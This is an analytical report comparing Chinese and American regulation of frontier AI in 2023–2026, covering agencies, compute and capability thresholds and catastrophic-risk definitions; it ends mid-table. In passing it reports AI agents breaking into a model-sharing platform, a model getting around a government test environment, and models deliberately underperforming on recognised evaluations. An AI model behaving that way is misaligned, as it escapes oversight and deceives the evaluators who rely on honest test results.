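# How China and the United States Regulate Frontier AI Risk

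## Frontier AI risk and who regulates it in each country

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, explaining a chemistry paper and operating a computer on someone's behalf. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 is unremarkable today. American and Chinese developers build most of these models, and since 2023 officials in both countries have come to treat a model's capabilities as a hazard in themselves, regardless of who uses it. Chinese regulators began by controlling what the public reads and addressed capability later. American federal officials began with safety testing, dropped much of it in 2025, and resumed it in spring 2026 after Anthropic announced a model that it would not put on general sale.

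Most technology rules govern how a technology is used or what it produces. For example, lending law applies to a bank that uses software to reject loan applicants, and a website is liable for publishing a forbidden text. China's early AI rules governed outputs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in 2023, and *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces both regulations to the Communist Party's worry about losing control of information. Such rules are designed for harms that occur in a particular product, where an inspector can find them.

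The case for regulating what a model can do, rather than how it is used, is that a list of permitted uses will not restrain the people most likely to misuse it. If a model can find the flaws in a hospital's software, anyone who gets hold of the model can find them too. Such capabilities therefore need to be identified before release, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights (the numbers that training produces, which others can download and run), because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But the same capability nearly always has legitimate uses. A model that finds a flaw for an intruder will also find it for the engineer who has to patch it, so a regulator who restricts the model restricts both.

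### Three dangers

Cyberattack is the best-documented risk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering, and the maintainers have since patched these flaws. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which means there was no separate hacking product for regulators to ban.

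Much of what stops a malicious person from making a biological or chemical weapon is a lack of practical know-how. Published papers do not fully convey it, but a model that answers follow-up questions and spots mistakes in a procedure might supply some of it. Defenders can patch software within days, but they have nothing comparable for a pathogen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China's second AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from September 2025, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its catalog of risks.

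Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Its extreme form is the most speculative of the dangers, but Chinese officials have put it in writing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to the first framework, of September 2024, whose drafters would not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for power. The 2025 version added that this could begin with a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies addressed a more everyday form in guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. Two incidents that summer made this form hard to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's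 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and in August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Who regulates in China

The CAC is the main regulator of public AI services. It started out managing internet content and expanded after 2020 into cybersecurity, data and algorithms. Under measures issued in 2023, a company must pass a security review and file with the CAC before it offers a generative AI service to the public. CAC teams also audit services and, according to Singer and Sheehan, look closely at how models respond to politically sensitive questions. The detailed requirements come from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee with ties to the CAC. Its draft security requirements for generative AI made it clearer to companies how to comply, though compliance remained burdensome.

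Several ministries share the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications and software companies, while the Ministry of Public Security runs the police, investigates computer crime and enforces network-security rules. Both signed the 2023 measures, as did the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Singer and Sheehan interpret the commission's place as second signatory as a sign that Beijing wanted to weigh growth against control.

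China's Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. By July 2026 it was reportedly leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). The Ministry of State Security runs intelligence and the secret police. It influences AI policy by warning about threats, but does not register AI services.

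According to Trivium, a consultancy, Chinese regulators had no standard mechanism as of July for blocking a model before release or deciding who could have it. The filing duty does not provide one because it applies to services offered to the public, and the underlying model can be distributed in other ways, such as by download.

### Who regulates in the United States

No American agency has the CAC's general authority over AI services. The closest to a specialist AI agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office, which was recently renamed, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.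 Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure a model's capabilities rather than its refusals (NIST, 2026).

CAISI cannot stop a release or compel a company to take part, and its standing inside the government is uncertain. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

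The June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary federal testing of advanced models and gave three security and finance agencies their present roles. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered." The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own networks, but not to AI developers. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This choice puzzled some observers because most of the government's technical expertise in the field is in other agencies. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals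 Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the choice with fears for the financial sector and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's own activity on the subject.

Commerce has stronger authority through its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department sent a letter requiring such licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards.

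Only Congress could give any of these agencies a general power over frontier models, and it has not done so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law. In late August, a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to take it up, and one congressman was pushing for a September session (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The states have moved faster, and both California and New York have enacted laws aimed at frontier developers. A California law reaches much of the industry because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

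### Which instruments bind

News reports often call all of these things "rules," though a company may ignore some of them without breaking any law.

| Country | Instrument | Issued by | Does it bind developers? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law |
| China | Departmental measures | CAC and other ministries | Yes, if they offer a covered service | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
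| China | National standards | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on AI security | Mostly recommendations in form, though regulators rely on them | Security requirements for generative AI |
| China | Guidance framework | Standards bodies under the CAC's guidance | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| United States | Federal statute | Congress | Yes | None specific to frontier models; export-control law applies |
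| United States | Executive order | President | Not by itself; it directs federal agencies | June 2026 order |
| United States | Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | Only a company that chooses to sign | CAISI testing agreements |
| United States | State law | State legislature and governor | Yes, if the law covers them | SB 53 in California, RAISE Act in New York |

China has no general AI law. In 2025 its legislators instead added an AI clause to the existing Cybersecurity Law, which Compliance Week sees as typical of a government that extends the legal instruments it has. Most of the practical detail is therefore in lower-ranking documents, where the line between binding and advisory is less clear. A standard may formally be a recommendation, but a company that needs an official to approve its filing has a strong reason to meet it. The governance frameworks are even further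 from law. They are written for the regulators of particular industries to adapt, so they are better evidence of where rules may go than of what a developer must do now.

The United States also blurs the line between voluntary and compulsory regulation, but does so through export controls. Section 3 of the June 2026 order rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing of new models. That same month, according to Mills, Commerce told one developer that it needed licenses to export two of its models. These are compatible because the export power comes from a statute and concerns foreign access. Still, a company deciding whether to join a voluntary program is dealing with a government that can require licenses to export its models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the leading laboratories were cooperating partly to avoid "more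 draconian steps."

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: The CAC and six other agencies issued China's interim measures on generative AI services.
- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order that asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military applications.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI.
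- September 2024: China published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, with loss of control among the risks.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day in office.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, and China released the second version of its framework.
- December 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which the legislature later amended.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organizations.
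- May 2026: Commerce signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Chinese agencies issued their guidelines on AI agents.
- June 2026: Trump signed the order on voluntary testing.
- July 2026: Xi Jinping called in a public speech for AI to remain under human control.
- August 2026: The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported.
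- September 2026: China's state security minister named two American models as signs of a growing cyber threat, and the CAC released Framework 3.0 the next day.

### What Mythos changed in Washington

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before other developers produced something similar, which it expected to happen soon. A private company had in effect made a national security decision by choosing who would have the strongest hacking tool yet built, and federal agencies were among those asking for access.

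The Trump administration had shown little interest in frontier AI risk. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Two months before the Axios report, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After the April announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system modeled on drug approval.

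The licensing idea was dropped, and even the voluntary version nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly objected that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump signed a softened order twelve days later.

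Observers disagree about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, saw a fundamental break with the earlier hands-off policy. CSIS thought Mythos had done very little to alter the administration's approach, because the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The text of the order better supports CSIS's view, but CSIS was judging the order alone, and the export letter is much stricter. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, quotes a description of the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." That overstates what the government can legally require domestically, though it may fairly describe how the arrangement felt to Anthropic.

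Mythos also renewed discussion of AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration had not wanted a safety dialogue and changed its mind directly because of the model. In May, before a summit of the two countries' leaders, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about plans for official AI talks. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* interpreted this as the first time since Geneva that the subject had clearly returned to the two governments' public agenda.

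### What Mythos changed in Beijing

Chinese officials saw the same capability as something an adversary had and they lacked. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, describes officials who regard Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resent that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary use. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, calls the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China cannot leave in American hands alone. Trivium describes a second worry, that if a Chinese company released an equally capable open-weight model, anyone could use it against China.

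In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control," and for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control" (*Full text* of Xi's speech, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she does not find clear evidence that the leadership shares Western researchers' worry about systems whose goals diverge from their makers'. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu ties the change of tone to Chinese models approaching the frontier, since rules on applications seemed sufficient while those models lagged.

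Neither writer attributes the change to Mythos alone, and doing so would be a mistake, since the CAC's framework had included loss of control since 2024. The link between Mythos and China's alarm about cyberattacks is firmer. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's own journal naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and turn them into weapons. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now carry out complex attacks quickly and at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not mention China's own offensive operations.

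Chen listed six risks, beginning with the threat that AI-written rumors pose to political and ideological security, the same concern that had shaped the CAC's rules from the start. The ministry has added risks from what models can do, such as hacking, to its concern about content. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The framework that the CAC released the following day is guidance, so it could not by itself provide the power to hold back a model, a power that Trivium had found missing in July.

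## Which models are covered: compute, capability and public reach

An agency can regulate only the frontier models that the law covers, and the two countries define those models very differently. California and New York look at how much computation was used to train a model and then at the company's revenue. The June 2026 order relies on a secret test of hacking ability. Chinese law covers services that could sway or mobilize the public, and the newest Chinese guidance proposes grading risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These tests don't always cover the same models. For example, M4, a flagship model that the Chinese developer MiniMax released on 3 December 2026, very probably falls under the Chinese rule but not under either state law.

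### Compute and revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. To count as a foundation model, a system must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to predict protein shapes would fall outside the law however much computing went into it.

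An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, this would cost roughly $140 million, so a company would not reach 10^26 operations by accident.

SB 53 counts the computing operations from every stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then improve it by fine-tuning on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing to cross the threshold, so the law covers it before the run is finished.

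Companies that build on other developers' models are harder to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law, whose definitions match California's, leaves out firms that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model. A bank that builds a chatbot on Claude is plainly not covered. But the statute's compute count includes "the original training run" as well as changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model." If a startup downloads another company's 10^26-operation model and retrains it for a week, the wording could mean either that the startup has produced a frontier model with very little hardware of its own, or that only its own week of computing counts.

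A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer," with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue of every kind counts, so Alibaba would exceed the threshold on its shopping business alone. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would not. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the threshold was originally $100 million, and the bill's supporters raised it to meet opponents' objections.

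The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models." It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. The order defined these models mostly by capability, as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

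No agreed tests for these abilities existed in 2023, so the order directed Commerce to write technical conditions. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The general threshold survives in state law, but without the order's capability language or its lower threshold for biology.

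| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Model covered | Developer with the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 on mainly biological sequence data | Any company developing such a model |
| SB 53 | In force | Foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue |
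| RAISE Act as first signed | Replaced March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; or a model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million | Developer of at least one frontier model with more than $100 million in total compute spending |
| RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

New York adopted California's definitions in 2026, after first enacting different ones. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 relied on what a developer had spent on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version also covered distillation, the practice of using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed that text and adopted the California definitions. The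 governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the amendment narrowed the class of large developers. For example, a laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the December text but is not one now. The amendment also removed the distillation clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December it does not yet bind any developer.

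The New York State Senate's bill has two limits particular to that state. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or run a frontier model in New York, which gives officials a list of those developers. Still, the definitions in both states rely on developers to count their own computing operations. An official who doubted a company's figure would have to reconstruct it from chip purchases and electricity bills.

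### Tested capability

The June 2026 order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, with no compute or revenue threshold. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The government's test tasks and that level are secret, but public tests of this kind typically give a model a piece of software and score whether it can find a flaw and write code to exploit it.

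The NSA director makes the decision and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the order has the director determine the threshold. It also lets developers ask the government whether a particular model meets the designation, without specifying which official answers. This makes little difference in practice, because whoever controls the secret test and its passing score also controls which models pass.

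Under the order, a developer can voluntarily submit a model for benchmarking while it is still under development. If the developer does not, the NSA can presumably buy access after release like any other customer. By then the designation is much less useful, because its main purpose is to let federal officials and selected defenders work with a model before others have it.

Designation identifies a model as useful for defense as well as hazardous. The order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

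This trigger covers some models that a compute threshold misses. A small model that is exceptionally good at hacking would qualify, whatever it cost to train and whoever made it. A modest model that someone had retrained for hacking would also qualify, if the NSA was able to examine it.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although Biden's definition would have included it. This gap may be smaller for general models. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning, and a model strong in those areas is likely to be strong in chemistry and biology too. The clearest omission is specialized biological models, which are unlikely to be good at hacking.

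Secrecy makes the threshold hard for developers to plan around. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but does not require them to publish a list of covered models. A company can calculate its training compute a year ahead, but it has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered.

### Public reach

China's 2023 generative AI measures apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, regardless of model size. Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing with the CAC.

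The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" in November 2018, before ChatGPT existed, in rules on security assessments for internet services. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video and live streaming, along with any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilize them for specific activities. The authorities were worried about rumors and crowds. The definition does not address software flaws or pathogens, and it sets no minimum number of users.

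It is hard to argue that a general chatbot falls outside the second part, because it will discuss current events with anyone who asks and can write a thousand different posts in support of the same cause. The provider of a tool that only turns engineering drawings into parts lists has a stronger case for exemption. Each provider first judges whether its product is covered, and the regulator can disagree.

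The measures expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. This exemption is sensible for a rule about public opinion, but it leaves significant frontier risks uncovered. If a Chinese company built an equivalent of Mythos Preview and gave it to about fifty selected organizations, as Anthropic did, the measures as written would not require a filing, because the company would not be offering a public service. The same is true of a model that a developer uses only internally, even though a loss of control could occur before any public release. SB 53's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, does not depend on release, and the law requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

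The Chinese trigger also covers many services that don't use frontier models. An app that writes love poems with a small, old model may have to file, while a laboratory training the country's most capable system does not have to until it opens the service to the public. Both results are consistent with the purpose of the measures, but they make the number of Chinese filings a poor measure of how many dangerous models the state has examined.

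### Graded risk

China's newest guidance, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, among other dimensions, and then matching precautions to the grade. Its first appendix covers the grading principles.

Application scenario means where the system is used. An error matters more when a model adjusts equipment at an electrical substation than when it drafts advertisements, because it could cut off a city's power. Level of intelligence is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the American idea of a capability threshold. Scale means how many people or systems depend on the application. A flaw in a widely used application does more harm than the same flaw in a pilot project. The statement of principles in Framework 3.0 gives no figures for these criteria, so grading a system requires judgment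 in a way that applying the 10^26 compute threshold does not.

Grading is a fairly recent addition. The first framework, from 2024, sorted risks by kind. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists these as risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and indirect effects on society such as lost jobs. The second version began "exploring risk grading methods," according to the CAC's announcement, and included grading by sector among its governance measures. Regulators can use a list of risks to decide what to look for, but they need a ranking to justify treating one system more strictly than another.

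The framework is only guidance, so a higher grade does not change a developer's legal duties. The scheme could still shape later rules because TC260 is China's most influential AI standards body, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

It is also unclear who would have enough information to assign the grade. Framework 3.0 divides safety responsibilities among model developers, service providers and users. The developer knows most about the model's intelligence, while the hospital or power company knows the scenario. For an ordinary commercial service, the two can share this information.

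Open-weight models are much harder to grade. Before a company publishes a model for download, nobody knows where it will run or on how many machines, so two of the three dimensions are unknown at the last point when a decision could change the outcome. A grader would have to rely on the third, the model's level of intelligence, which amounts to a capability test. The framework warns that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that no developer can repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in the 2025 version about the abuse of open-source models, but the three dimensions suit services better than downloadable models.

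### MiniMax's M4 under each test

Developers rarely publish a total for training compute. Outsiders estimate it with a rule of thumb:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words or images that it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training process works backward to work out how to correct the error. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and these counts apply only to those active parameters.

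M4 is a model of this type. MiniMax (2026) gives it 2.74 trillion parameters in total, of which 66 billion are active for each token. The number of training tokens used here, 40 trillion, is an assumption. It is close to the 36 trillion that Alibaba disclosed for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The estimate is then:

*6 × (66 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25*

That is about a sixth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Later training also counts, and MiniMax used the equivalent of 20 percent of pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to about 1.9 × 10^25, a little under a fifth of the threshold. M4 would have needed about 250 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with pre-training alone, or about 210 trillion with reinforcement learning in the same proportion.

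The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five to change the legal answer. Doubling the assumed number of tokens gives only 3.8 × 10^25. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, which matters for a model that can take in a million tokens at once. MiniMax also trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them, and the statutes do not mention merging. An official could reasonably ask whether the 20 percent includes all 28. Using total parameters instead of active ones is the easiest way to get a badly wrong result, because it yields 6.6 × 10^26 and wrongly puts M4 far above the threshold.

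So under both state definitions M4 is not a frontier model, and MiniMax's revenue does not come into it. (The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, so on the same estimate M4 would be covered there.)

M4's status under the June 2026 order is unknown. MiniMax reports that M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it measured, including coding and computer use. Those skills are useful for hacking, but MiniMax's results are not enough to predict how M4 would score on the NSA's tasks. A Chinese company is unlikely to submit an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Since M4 is on sale abroad, the NSA could test it through the same paid interface as other customers. If the NSA then designated the model, the order would not oblige MiniMax to do anything.

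The Chinese rule applies most clearly to M4. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (Liu, 2026) reports domestic prices of 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens. MiniMax sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The 2023 measures count supplying a model through an API as providing a service. MiniMax could argue that it sells only to businesses and that those businesses, not MiniMax, serve the public, but a company that sells general-purpose text generation to anyone would struggle to show that the public is not among its users.

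Framework 3.0 would not give M4 a single grade. M4 would presumably rank near the top of the Chinese field on level of intelligence, but MiniMax promotes it for scenarios ranging from games and video to finance and chip design. A game studio's use of M4 and a bank's could therefore receive different grades, and both grades could change as the number of users grew.

### The argument over compute

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer knows its planned training compute before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, so it can find out whether the law applies while there is still time to prepare. The total is also easy to check, because an auditor can compare it with invoices and machine logs, and does not need access to the model or a team of biological weapons experts.

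A model also cannot change the count of operations used to train it, but it may be able to distort the results of a capability test. Framework 3.0 cites industry reports that some models, on recognizing a test environment, have deliberately performed worse to get a more favorable result.

Another argument for compute thresholds is fairness. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A threshold that only an expensive training run can cross roughly does that, and most startups can tell they are exempt without hiring a lawyer.

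Efficiency gains are the main difficulty with compute thresholds. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, in 2024, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

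If the estimate above is about right, MiniMax trained M4 with roughly the compute that outsiders attribute to GPT-4, yet M4 is far more capable. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, an ability that first appears in a model just above the law's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will be available at 1.6 × 10^25 in less than three years, to developers whom the law does not cover.

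Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that it gives early warning. The leading laboratories spend the most, so a new danger will usually appear first in a model above the threshold, and regulators will hear of it before other companies catch up. This is a good argument for keeping a compute test, but it depends on somebody being able to use the warning to influence the companies that follow, and SB 53 gives California no duties to enforce against a developer below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be necessary.

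Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. At 10^25, the law would cover M4, but also many older, weaker models whose developers used compute less efficiently. Any fixed threshold has this problem, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability.

Another possible answer is to revise the threshold regularly, and California provided for this in a weak form. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The first set is due by 1 January 2027, according to a separate analysis from the California Legislature. The department can advise legislators that the definition is out of date, but they do not have to act on that advice.

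Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. When a company trains a new, smaller model on a frontier model's outputs, the larger model's operations do not seem to count toward the new model's total, because the statutes add up only the original training run and later changes to the same model. New York's first text dealt with this through its $5 million distillation clause. The clause was understandably unattractive, because enforcing it means proving where a model's training data came from, and the company that knows has no reason to disclose it. Defenders of the threshold can add that a distilled model is usually less capable than the one it learned from, whose developer is already covered. That argument is weaker if the distilled model reaches the public without the original's safeguards.

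Both state laws also count only the computing used for training, which leaves out other ways to improve a model's performance. A model often does better on a hard problem if its operator uses more computing to run it, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Better software tools around the model can have a similar effect.

A capability test avoids all these problems because it measures what people are worried about. But officials cannot test a model before it exists, and the 2026 order depends on developers to submit theirs. The test's details are also secret. There are good reasons for this, since a company could train its model to do well or badly on published tasks, and attackers could use a detailed list of what worries the NSA. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to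 companies in and out of favor with the White House.

Regulators can combine the two kinds of test, using compute as an easy first screen and capability as the deciding test. Biden's order, as written, took this approach. SB 53 keeps part of it. The law uses compute to decide who is covered, then requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That second step doesn't reach the developer of a model like M4, and neither state law requires that developer to test for dangerous capabilities.

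## Which dangers are assessed and how they are tested

California's SB 53 covers a few kinds of disaster above a minimum size. China's Framework 3.0 covers a much wider range of risks, from AI systems making up facts to humans losing control of them. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, and Framework 3.0 is only guidance. The most informative published results therefore come from government institutes and research laboratories, and nobody is required to act on them.

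### What counts as a catastrophe in California

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
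- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude many cases. If a model defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. The oversight condition matters even more. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is providing human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the hacking clause even if it causes $5 billion in damage.

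The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a chemistry textbook therefore doesn't count, though correcting a novice's mistakes might, because a textbook can't provide that help.

The federal test under the June 2026 order is narrower because its classified benchmark covers only hacking. But it measures what a model can do with or without a person directing it, so it would detect the hacking ability of the tool that the power-grid attacker used. CAISI has a wider remit that includes biological and chemical weapons, although the federal government has focused almost entirely on cyberattacks since Mythos.

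### The risks in Framework 3.0

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from.

| Category | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | Invented facts, poisoned training data, theft of a model's weights |
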